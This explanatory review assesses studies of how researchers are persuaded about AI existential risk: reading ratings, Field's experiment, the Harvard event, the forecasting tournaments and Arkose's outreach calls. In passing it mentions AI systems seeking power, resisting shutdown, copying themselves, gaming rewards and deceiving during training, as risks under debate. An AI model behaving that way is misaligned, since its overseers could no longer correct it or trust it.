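In Gates's interviews, the effect of the arguments could not be separated from the effect of the friendly person making them. Texts and talks should be easier to study because many people can read or hear exactly the same thing. Five studies have used texts, talks or organised debates, lasting from five minutes to about 80 hours. Only Field's assigned arguments to participants at random. The other four recorded how people rated some material, or what they thought before and after an event, and causes other than the material or event could explain many of the answers.

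### What conference authors liked to read

In 2022 Gates and Collin Burns, a machine-learning researcher, ran a pilot study in which 28 researchers looked at introductory materials on AI safety. The participants came from a random selection of people with 2021 papers at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. They rated each item from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Gates and Burns combined the three ratings to rank the items.

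A series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor and co-author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", ranked first. Next were a recorded talk by Gates and an essay by the language-model researcher Sam Bowman, then pieces by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Stuart Russell. Pieces by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, who both worked for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, ranked last. Many people who already worry about AI risk admire these last pieces, so anyone who picks readings for researchers by their own taste may choose poorly.

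In their comments, the authors asked for empirical evidence and said they would rather hear from AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches and found much of the talk of existential risk speculative.

Steinhardt discusses this difference in taste in passages of the series that Field later quoted. People who take what he calls an engineering approach start from existing systems and look for faults that are already serious, or that are minor now and likely to get worse. The boat that circled for bonus points fits this approach. People who take a philosophical approach think about the limit of very advanced systems, and they are willing to use thought experiments that no current system could act out, such as the calculation about an agent and its off switch.

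Carlsmith's argument is a long philosophical chain. As the Forecasting Research Institute summarises it, he gave a 65% chance that by 2070 people will be able to build AI systems that plan and act strategically, and an 80% chance that they will have strong incentives to do so. He gave 40% to the claim that systems which never seek power will be much harder to build than attractive-looking ones that do, and 65% to some of them seeking power in ways that cause over a trillion dollars of damage. Multiplying these (0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65) gives about 14%, and further steps took him to about 5% for an existential catastrophe. A reader who changes the 40% to 10% gets about 3% from the same multiplication. No experiment available in 2021 could have settled which figure was right, so people used to measuring things might dislike the argument.

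But the pilot measured whether researchers liked a text, and some readers of the results objected that this is a poor guide to whether the text persuades anyone. An article on an unrelated subject could have received the highest ratings. Steinhardt's four-post series is mostly about how AI systems change in kind as they grow. It hardly argues for catastrophic risk, which comes up mainly in part of the last post. The researchers may have liked his series best because he asked them to accept less than the other writers did.

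Gates and Burns did not ask the 28 authors whether any of the materials had changed their minds, and nobody followed up with them later, so claims about lasting effects are untested. One defence of the winning series is that it could lead researchers to think about the subject and reach the worrying conclusions themselves months later. Another guess is that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt and carry on as before, but would come away from Gates's talk knowing that alignment is a real research field.

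The ranking might also reflect respect for the writers more than interest in what they wrote. Gates's talk is some evidence against this, since it did well even though Gates was not an AI researcher. But raters may have favored the talk because Gates was running the survey and had not yet paid them. Giving readers the same essay under different names would show how much the writer's name affects the ratings.

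### Five minutes of reading

Field tested persuasion more directly. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, read a passage that took less than five minutes, and then rated the statements again. Survey software chose one of four passages at random for each person:

- an excerpt from Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", the 2014 reply described earlier
- an excerpt from "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, which is mostly about the dangers of other technologies
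- an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
- a WIRED article about a technique for blocking malicious use of AI, which served as the control because it mentions neither AGI nor existential risk

Russell's passage got the best reception. Readers' views moved slightly towards concern, but the changes were too small and uncertain to attribute to any of the readings. Even Aschenbrenner's dramatic story and the WIRED article produced similar responses. Some readers disliked extrapolation from trends, and one objected that, by the same logic, transistors would become smaller than the Planck length, which is far below the size of any particle.

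Field suggests that people hold robust worldviews and may be defensive about them. The study was too small to support this, though it could be true. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage if they divided evenly.

A rough calculation shows how much a study of this size could miss. Answers to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated had a standard deviation of 1.19 on the five-point scale. Suppose that people's answers before and after the reading have a correlation of 0.8, which is a guess but a plausible one for answers given minutes apart. The changes would then have a standard deviation of

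1.19 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) ≈ 0.75,

and the difference between the average change for one passage and for the control would have a standard error of

0.75 × √(1/22 + 1/22) ≈ 0.23.

The true difference would need to be about 0.64 points, or 2.8 standard errors, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. That is equivalent to nearly two-thirds of Russell's readers moving a full step towards concern while the control group did not change. Hardly any five-minute reading on any subject could shift professionals' views that much.

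If a passage moved one reader in five by a full step, that would be an excellent result for five minutes of reading, but a study of this size would detect it only about one time in seven. Detecting it reliably would take around 220 readers for each passage, or 880 in all. At Field's response rate, that would require about 11,000 invitations, roughly half the number AI Impacts sent for its 2023 survey. The experiment is therefore feasible, and it would be more useful than another poll.

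The effect is also harder to interpret for two reasons. People who have just rated a statement may repeat their answer to be consistent, which would hide a real change. About a fifth of the participants left before the final part, and if those who found the reading annoying were more likely to leave, the remaining answers would be more favourable than those of the whole group.

Field's result makes a very large effect unlikely. It also casts some doubt on Field's hope that better communication would reduce scepticism, since most of the people contacted were conference authors and none of the passages clearly changed their views. But a sceptic reading a short excerpt has little chance to raise an objection and hear an answer.

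### An hour at Harvard

People had a little more time at a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk non-profit, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin raised objections he had collected from colleagues and others. One was that language models learn from human writing and may therefore understand human goals better than earlier kinds of AI.

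*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's answers to the same anonymous questions before and after the event. Kestin and Soares could match the two surveys for 89 of the about 180 people present. The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded. Among those 89 people, the median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

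The medians exaggerate the change because attendees chose from seven ranges, and the two medians are midpoints of neighbouring ranges. The average rose by only six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Those who had heard least about the subject changed their answers most.

| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change, in points |
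|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

The remaining attendee had heard nothing about the arguments. Sixty percent of the newcomers moved up. None of the experts did, and two of them (20%) moved down.

"Expert" is also misleading here, because "expert level" was the top answer when Kestin and Soares asked how much people had heard or read about the arguments that AI could threaten humanity. Someone who had read widely on the subject but never trained a model could choose it. The published occupations have no separate category for AI researchers. About a quarter of the 89 worked in scientific fields outside academia, another quarter worked outside science and academia, 13 were retired and eight were academics. These results describe a public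 audience in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and applying them to conference authors, let alone technical leaders, would be a stretch.

It could also be chance that none of the ten experts moved up. Of the 32 people who had heard "a great deal", 7 moved up, and if each expert had been as likely to, there would still be an 8% chance that none of the ten would. Perhaps people who know an argument well learn little from hearing it again. Kestin and Soares suggest instead that the experts found more in the objections Kestin raised, but they call the result tentative.

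The question about familiarity came only after the event, so the talk itself may have influenced the answers. People who found the talk eye-opening might have decided that they had known little before it, and people who found nothing new in it might have felt more expert. Either reaction would produce some of the pattern in the table.

The audience was also unusual before Soares spoke. About 93% already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement about extinction, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The years between the surveys may explain part of the gap, but people who spend an evening on a book with this title are clearly not representative of Harvard.

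Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the arguments. People who see the same questions again after listening to a persuasive speaker for an hour can guess how their answers are supposed to have changed. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this. They also take attendees' greater confidence afterwards as a sign that beliefs really changed, but people can also become more confident for bad reasons. A stronger study might assign some people to hear an equally able sceptic. If audiences simply follow the speaker, that group's answers would move in the opposite direction.

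Soares had a stake in the result, since he co-wrote the book, gave the talk and helped write the study of its effects. His involvement is no reason to doubt the counts, and the abstract openly reports that the experts moved in the other direction. Still, it would be worth having someone else repeat the study and ask the audience again a few months later, as Gates did after the interviews.

### Four months of forecasting for money

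The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran much longer, from June to October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, disease and other causes. (One of the institute's posts reverses the two numbers.) Only 32 of the experts specialised in AI.

Participants first forecast alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), superforecasters then discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Next, the institute merged superforecaster and expert groups so that they could argue with each other, and everyone submitted new individual forecasts. The institute gave prizes for good written reasoning.

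It was harder to pay participants for accuracy on the long-range questions, because forecasts about 2100 can't be checked until then. For these questions, the institute used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and scored better the closer they came. This rewards people for understanding their opponents, but participants could predict each other's answers perfectly and still be wrong about 2100.

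The institute ended up with these median forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's post on AI risk:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side substantially changed the other's views after four months of discussion. They think this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence like ideal statisticians, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially on questions where they can't be proved wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and they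 overestimated how worried everyone else was.

Scott Alexander offered a simpler explanation in *The Extinction Tournament*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He suspected that many participants had hardly met the arguments about extinction before, and that the AI experts might have included people who make robot arms. A couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, might not have been enough for anyone to absorb the arguments. Peter McCluskey, a participant, had by contrast spent so much time among people impressed by AI that he "was unprepared to explain" why it deserved more attention.

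Some participants also blamed the format. The experts and superforecasters had already been working for months when they met, and they didn't have to post on the forum. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One participant wanted live calls instead of comment threads. So the tournament is weaker evidence that debate fails to persuade people than the phrase "four months of debate" suggests.

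It is also weak evidence about technical leaders. The experts included well-published AI researchers from leading universities and companies, but also graduate students and generalists from think tanks. Even if half of the AI experts directed research, which is a generous estimate, that would be only 16 people. About 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, so they were hardly typical of their fields.

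Disagreement about when AGI will arrive seems to account for only part of the gap between the superforecasters and the AI experts, although Gates's interviews had made it look like the main obstacle. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AGI would arrive by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or has an equally profound effect. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times without the assumption.

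The groups also agreed more about what to do than about the probabilities. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the various dangers. A superforecaster could think extinction from AI very unlikely and still want more people to work on preventing it.

Some of the short-range forecasts can now be checked. Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters, who were the less worried group, did so by more. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that across this and three other tests of AI progress, superforecasters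 had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

This doesn't settle who was right about extinction. Over all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. People who did well were as worried about the long run as people who did badly. A simple rule that extended existing trends beat the typical individual forecaster. That gives some support to Aschenbrenner, whose graphs have been criticized, but the rule did well partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly.

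### Eight weeks with the other side

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people, more conversation and a single subject. It brought together 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify what they disagree about and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project in detail.

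Of the 11 sceptics, nine were superforecasters and two were experts, and all had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended or approved them. None of these descriptions suggests that a participant headed a laboratory, and the participants appear only under aliases, so the study cannot show how technical leaders would have behaved.

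The sceptics began by reading Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays and other material on AI risk. Most of them also attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks each participant had a video call, usually moderated, with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's view. Between calls they argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when the tone became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

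They were forecasting whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

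Almost all of the narrowing came from the concerned side, where six people lowered their forecasts and none raised them. The news influenced them at least as much as the arguments did. Three of the six said they lowered their forecasts because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release. Only one cited a better understanding of a point in the debate, namely how often other species died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one more corrected a typing error.

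The participants had listened to each other. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched those the other side had written for itself. The concerned participants knew that sceptics thought extinction would require many separate things to go wrong, that killing every human would be very hard, and that the case for risk was mostly theoretical. The sceptics could explain instrumental convergence, and one of them, under the alias Blake, wrote that his own side had given "no convincing argument" against treating it as a danger.

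These sceptics knew the arguments much better than anyone who ticks "know it well" on a questionnaire, and it made little difference to their estimates. This is some evidence against Field's view that unfamiliarity explains much of the scepticism. But Rosenberg and colleagues chose sceptics who had already been through a four-month tournament and still put the risk below 1%. Anyone the arguments could quickly persuade had probably stopped being a sceptic before the project began. The result is therefore much better evidence about convinced sceptics than about researchers meeting the arguments for the first time.

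Opponents in other adversarial collaborations also commonly fail to convert each other. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such a project reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. Many said they better understood when each theory holds. These scholars could at least run studies together, whereas the forecasters had no way to test what AI will do by 2100.

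### What the disagreement turned on

The forecasters spent much of the project looking for earlier signs. They wanted "cruxes", meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk by 2100. The team turned 33 of about 250 ideas into quick forecasts and studied four in more depth.

A crux can change a person's estimate only by a limited amount, because the current estimate should equal the average of the two possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each is. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who starts at 25% and sees a 20% chance that some reassuring event will happen. If the event would lower the estimate to 6.2%, then the more likely outcome, that it doesn't happen, must raise the estimate slightly, to 29.7%, since 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.

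The same rule limits sceptics even more. Someone who now gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever putting it above 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. Even an open-minded sceptic cannot consistently think a large change in their view is likely, though one may still happen.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to about 21.5, a reduction of only about 5%. No other question was expected to narrow it more.

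The sceptics said a real demonstration would affect them far more than another theoretical argument, and the concerned participants would be reassured if years of progress produced no such demonstration. Otherwise, the concerned participants found questions about alignment research most informative, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technology and AI systems that actually sought power. Near-term economic effects, though often argued about in public, mattered little to either group.

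The two sides agreed on more than one would expect from their headline numbers. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically important fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned 40%, that AI would lead to at least one of several terrible results within the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

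Much of the gap therefore concerns speed, though the sceptics also doubted that AI systems would often develop deadly goals and expected society to respond better. The very strict definition of catastrophe accounts for some of the rest. When the question was about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median rose to 1% and the concerned group's to 32%. Several sceptics did not find 1% comforting. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of losing that many people. An outreach worker who wanted these sceptics to support precautions would be wasting effort by trying to argue them up to 25%.

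The two groups' forecasts began from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so they wanted strong evidence before accepting that it would soon change completely. The concerned participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents. They were also more willing to trust an argument with several steps, while the sceptics thought such arguments had a poor record as forecasts. This resembles the difference between Steinhardt's philosophers and engineers. It also helps to explain why both the conference authors who rated readings and the superforecasters who spent 80 hours on the subject asked for evidence from real systems.

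Another highly informative crux for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. This may be simple conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign that something important had happened. If so, a respected sceptic who became worried could persuade other sceptics, which the concerned group could not do in eight weeks of trying.

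## Outreach records: how researchers are approached and what follows

Outreach usually consists of an email from a stranger and, for the few who reply, a single conversation. The fullest record comes from Arkose, a non-profit that grew out of Gates's 2022 interviews and tried to draw experienced machine-learning professionals into safety research. Between December 2023 and June 2025, its staff held one-to-one calls with 311 people. Arkose described its audience as mid-career, which included doctoral students as well as professors, so its results are weak evidence about people who run laboratories.

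### Finding people and getting a reply

Arkose took most of its names from papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and picked the researchers who seemed most likely to benefit from a call. It emailed 200 to 500 people a week. The first message was barely personalized, and might differ only between academics and people in industry. About 2.3% of recipients responded, compared with 10% for Field's survey and 15% for the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which paid people and asked them only to fill in a questionnaire.

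The response rate fell from 2.9% to 1.7% after Gates handed over to a new director, Victoria Brook. Arkose thought this was partly because Brook worked on British time, which left American researchers only their mornings for a call, and partly because it had already written to the people it thought most promising. The second reason is more worrying for anyone who wants to repeat the project, because there may be few experienced researchers who will talk to a stranger about AI risk.

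Of the 311 calls, 179 came from email. The other participants applied on their own or were referred, often by organisations that already worked on AI safety, and generally knew more about it. Arkose judged that 46% of those who came through email had no prior knowledge of AI safety and another 25% had heard only vague arguments. Cold email therefore reached people who had not heard the case for catastrophic risk, which is hard to do with a course that people must seek out.

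### The call and the papers

The average call lasted 37 minutes, and 96% of participants had only one. With newcomers, the caller first explained why AI might cause large-scale harm, then discussed safety research close to the person's own field, and finally suggested jobs, grants or training. This agenda left little time for the kinds of objections Gates's interviewees raised.

Arkose found it useful to stress that safety is a serious field whose papers appear at top conferences and whose researchers can get grants. With professors, the caller often mentioned funds open at the time. These points address the practical reasons many of Gates's interviewees gave for declining to do alignment research.

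While a doctoral student in Tübingen, Marius Hobbhahn had arrived at much the same method. He is now at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. His *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022) draws on between 100 and 200 conversations, mostly with other doctoral students, ranging from brief chats beside a poster to long discussions.

He tried to connect each person's current work to a safety problem. If someone worked on reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, he suggested studying how to design the reward or how to infer a person's goals from their behaviour. If someone was making neural networks more capable, he suggested interpretability, the study of what happens inside the networks. A narrow topic in robotics was less directly connected to safety, so he offered several options and pursued the one that interested the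 person most.

Hobbhahn also found that doctoral students and postdocs tended to ignore a blog post but would take a paper seriously, even before peer review. However, the reading materials that researchers rated highest were a series of blog posts by a Berkeley professor. Perhaps readers want evidence that the writer is a real researcher, which either a paper or a well-known name can provide. Arkose's *AI Safety Papers* listed papers, posts and videos that an expert panel had helped to choose, and readers could filter the list by topic.

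After the call, Arkose offered to check in on people's goals, and 114 people set them. It also offered introductions to a panel of 41 safety experts. In an earlier count, 14 people gave feedback on an introduction. Nine had spoken to the expert within about six weeks, and all nine found the conversation valuable. The other five had not spoken to the expert in that time, though they had agreed to an introduction and were keen enough to fill in the form.

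### What the 78% means

Arkose's main result is that 78% of participants said the first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. But only 52% filled in the feedback form, and the 78% is a share of that group. Arkose's previous report gives the same response rate and 79% for acceleration. If the call did nothing for the people who didn't answer, it accelerated

0.52 × 0.79 ≈ 41%

of all participants. If it accelerated every one of them, the share would be 89%. The truth is probably closer to 41%, because someone who found a call useless has little reason to fill in a form about it.

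Participants answered straight after the call, in which a stranger had given them half an hour of free advice. According to Arkose's *Organizational Updates & Ways to Get Involved*, the question was how much they thought the call would change their involvement, so their answers are predictions.

Most respondents predicted a small change. Of the 86 people who had answered by then, 61.6% expected to be up to three months ahead, 13.9% expected three to twelve months, and three people (3.5%) expected a significant change of direction. Once 115 people had answered, the most common answer was one to three months, which 42 people chose. Arkose called an acceleration of that size "a great outcome" for a professor.

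Saying that a call accelerated someone's move into safety research implies that they would have made the move anyway. That makes sense for a doctoral student who already plans to apply for safety jobs and finds the right one sooner. It is hard to interpret for someone who had never heard of the field before the call. A three-month acceleration doesn't apply if they were never going to take up safety research, and it is far too low if the call led them to do so.

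Arkose used a second form, six months later, to ask people what they had done. After 223 calls, it had received 12 replies. Five people had applied for jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. These are the best figures in the record because they describe actions. But few people replied, and those who did were probably the keenest participants, so the figures show that a call can change someone's work but give almost no idea how often this happens.

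None of these figures has a comparison group. The calls took place during 18 months of rapid progress in AI, so researchers could have become interested in safety just by reading the news. Arkose could have asked half of the people who booked a call to wait six months, and then compared what the two groups had published. Conference papers are public, so this would not have required a survey. A reader asked Arkose whether it had tracked participants' later careers and papers, and Arkose replied that privacy made it hard to share individual successes. Privacy is a good reason to withhold names, but a count of later safety papers would not have identified anyone.

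Nobody could tell from the 2022 interviews how much depended on Gates personally, but Arkose's calls allow a comparison. There, 79% of the people who gave feedback on a call with Gates reported an acceleration, as did 76% of the 38 who gave feedback on a call with Brook. The numbers are small and both callers followed the same plan, but Gates's personality does not seem to explain the result.

### Why the money ran out

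Arkose said it needed $200,000 to run for another year. Several funders told Arkose it was close to meeting their standard, but it did not raise the money and closed in mid-2025. It got little feedback on why, but guessed that funders were worried clumsy outreach could make senior researchers less interested in safety.

The figures would also have made the decision hard. Arkose had received $693,000 in grants since mid-2023. If it spent all of that, each of the 311 calls cost about $2,200, including setting up the organisation and running its website. With 41% reporting an acceleration, that is about $5,400 for each person who reported one. If each of them gained two months, each month of earlier safety work cost about $2,700.

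That would be cheap compared with MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, which gives each fellow $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing, as well as housing and meals. But if only one in five of the people who reported an acceleration did any research sooner, the cost rises to about $13,600 a month, and a funder might as well pay for another fellow. The six-month replies are too few to show which case is closer to the truth.

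### Agreement and the next paper

Hobbhahn's conversations went better than he had expected. People were curious, and most let him make his case. Many thought at first that AI safety meant fairness or self-driving cars, and most worried more about governments using AI for surveillance than about a system with the wrong goals. After some discussion, they usually agreed that worrying about a system's goals was less crazy than it had sounded.

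Even people who agreed that the problem was very big and knew they could contribute rarely changed their work. This matches the 2022 interviews, where accepting the alignment argument had no visible connection with willingness to work on alignment. Hobbhahn's explanation is that doctoral students need publications to get a postdoc position, and that many academics regarded safety as too abstract or not serious. People often cared most about hearing how they could combine safety research with an academic career.

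Some researchers took part with less effort by describing their existing research in the language of AI safety. Hobbhahn admits he has done this himself and recommends pointing it out politely. The practice is also a problem for anyone who measures outreach by counting safety papers, because relabeled work would look like a success.

He eventually gave up trying to convince people. Instead he explained why some researchers worry and showed the listener a few realistic ways to contribute. He found that people were more willing to think aloud when they didn't feel he was selling them something, and that he became more willing to take their criticism seriously. He also came to value agreement even when it led to no new research, because academics review papers, teach students and help decide who gets funding. A professor who thinks safety is a reasonable subject can make a student's career in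 it much easier.

Postdocs and professors were the most dismissive, though Hobbhahn spoke to only a handful and some of the professors were intrigued. He suggests several reasons: their standing depends on their present field, they had little reason to defer to a doctoral student, and they had seen years of excitement about AI come to nothing. If professors dismissed him because he was junior, the same argument might persuade them if it came from a colleague of their own rank. If they had learned from past disappointments, they needed evidence that this time was different, and AI's progress since 2022 has provided a good deal of it. If their standing was at stake, neither a more senior speaker nor better evidence would help much.

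### Technical problems first, or extinction first?

Hobbhahn's firmest advice was to avoid being alarmist. When he began conversations by talking about extinction, people took him less seriously. Some thought he wanted attention, or was pressing them to act on a tiny chance of an enormous loss. He compares their reaction to his own scepticism about claims that nuclear power plants or fertiliser will end civilisation. He doubts those claims because he can't think of a detailed way for it to happen, and an academic who has never heard how AI could cause extinction is in the same position.

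Hobbhahn had more success with problems that the listener could recognise: nobody can see clearly what happens inside a large neural network, systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and a system that knows it is being trained may have a reason to deceive. A doctoral student can examine each of these claims without deciding whether AGI will arrive by 2040. Hobbhahn usually mentioned extinction only if someone asked about it.

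One argument for speaking plainly about catastrophic risk is that a researcher who hears only about unreliable systems may choose a problem that is easy to publish but has little to do with catastrophe, and has no reason to prefer a harder one. The habit of relabelling old work shows how easily this can happen. Researchers also can't judge an argument they haven't heard. And if they later discover that the friendly person who talked to them about robustness was mainly worried about human extinction, they may feel tricked.

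Plain statements from respected people can also make it easier for others to speak. In April 2026, American and Chinese scholars, including Max Tegmark of MIT and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, spoke at a public meeting on Capitol Hill chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders. Tsinghua University's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) describes their joint warning. A junior researcher who raises the subject after that is following eminent scholars. But the speakers were addressing politicians and the public, who do not expect to hear a testable research problem at the outset.

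The right opening may also depend on the listener. An academic who replied to Hobbhahn's post had discussed AI safety with 30 to 50 faculty members over six years. In their experience, left-leaning academics often responded to arguments about bias and unemployment, and libertarians to arguments about censorship and military misuse. Conservatives were surprisingly open to arguments about extinction, perhaps because they already thought of civilisation as fragile.

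Arkose's callers did roughly the reverse of what Hobbhahn recommended, introducing large-scale risks before technical work. Many participants still said the call had helped, so mentioning catastrophe early doesn't always end the conversation. However, all of them had set aside half an hour for a call, and many had applied for one or been referred, while Hobbhahn was often talking to people who had walked past his poster.

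Hobbhahn's advice also dates from before ChatGPT, when a listener might never have heard a serious person say that AI could cause extinction. Most researchers have heard it by now, and avoiding the subject may look evasive. For conference authors and doctoral students, the evidence still favours starting with a technical problem, but the conversation should then explain how that problem could lead to disaster. This gives listeners the mechanism Hobbhahn thought was missing and keeps them from feeling misled later.

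An organisation like Arkose could test this cheaply by sending each researcher one of two opening emails at random, one about a technical problem and the other about extinction. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the response rate from 2.3% to 3.3%, it would need to send about 4,300 emails of each kind, which would take four to ten months at Arkose's pace. A reply shows curiosity rather than persuasion, so the organisation would also need to check what researchers in both groups were working on a year later.

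### Courses and fellowships

Most of the money and effort in outreach now goes into programmes and events that people choose to join. BlueDot Impact runs online courses that began as reading groups in Cambridge in 2021. MATS pairs fellows with experienced safety researchers. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation where Gates now works, holds workshops, often alongside the main machine-learning conferences. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists.

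| Channel | Time per person | People reached | What the organisers report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkose calls | 37 minutes on average | 311 in all | 78% of those who answered said the call sped up their involvement |
| BlueDot Impact courses | 25 to 40 hours | Over 10,000 in all | 25% of graduates in "impactful roles" within six months |
| MATS fellowships | 10 to 12 weeks | About 450 by early 2026 | 80% of those who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security |
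| FAR.AI workshops | One or two days | About 150 to 300 at each | Attendance, talks and testimonials |
| IDAIS meetings | About three days | Five meetings | Joint statements |

Results appear to improve with the time people put in, but the selection effect also grows. Someone who gives up three months for a fellowship in AI safety has usually already decided that the subject matters. The 80% figure is good evidence that MATS helps people enter the field, or at least chooses people who will, but it is poor evidence that the fellowship persuades anyone.

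An outside count produced a similar figure. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships, including some of people still taking part, and found that around 80% were working in AI safety and more than 10% had gone on to another fellowship. The author was still looking for collaborators to work out what the fellows would have done without the fellowships.

Applicants who just missed a place in the fellowship would be a good comparison group. Suppose that 80% of the weakest successful applicants and 60% of the strongest unsuccessful ones work in safety two years later. The fellowship would then have raised the share working in safety by roughly 20 percentage points. MATS first reviewed its applications centrally in summer 2026, which should make such a comparison easier. Its 2025 alumni survey cannot be used to estimate this effect, because the 123 respondents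 volunteered and the more engaged and successful alumni were heavily represented.

In an older survey, 10% of MATS alumni said the fellowship had sped up a publication by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. The gap between these figures and Arkose's 79% is more likely due to the choice of measure than to a 37-minute call doing more than a fellowship of several months. People can check when a paper came out, whereas "involvement" can mean anything from reading an article to changing jobs.

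BlueDot Impact had 400 people on its first AI safety course in 2022 and trained 3,500 in 2024. It has raised $71 million, partly for work on other subjects such as biosecurity, while Arkose could not raise $200,000. Hobbhahn's experience gives funders some reason for this preference. Bachelor's and master's students were often the most receptive people he met, while doctoral students had already committed to a topic. But students may change their plans and are years from directing any research, so a funder who expects AGI soon has less reason to wait for them.

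### Workshops for researchers and dialogues between countries

FAR.AI's workshops are a closer test of whether senior people listen to their peers. *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* records 149 participants in New Orleans. FAR.AI's *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) records over 300 in San Diego in December 2025, and more than 200 attended in London the following March. The speakers include research heads, professors and senior staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most of them already work on safety, so the growing attendance shows that the field is larger but may not show that many people have been persuaded.

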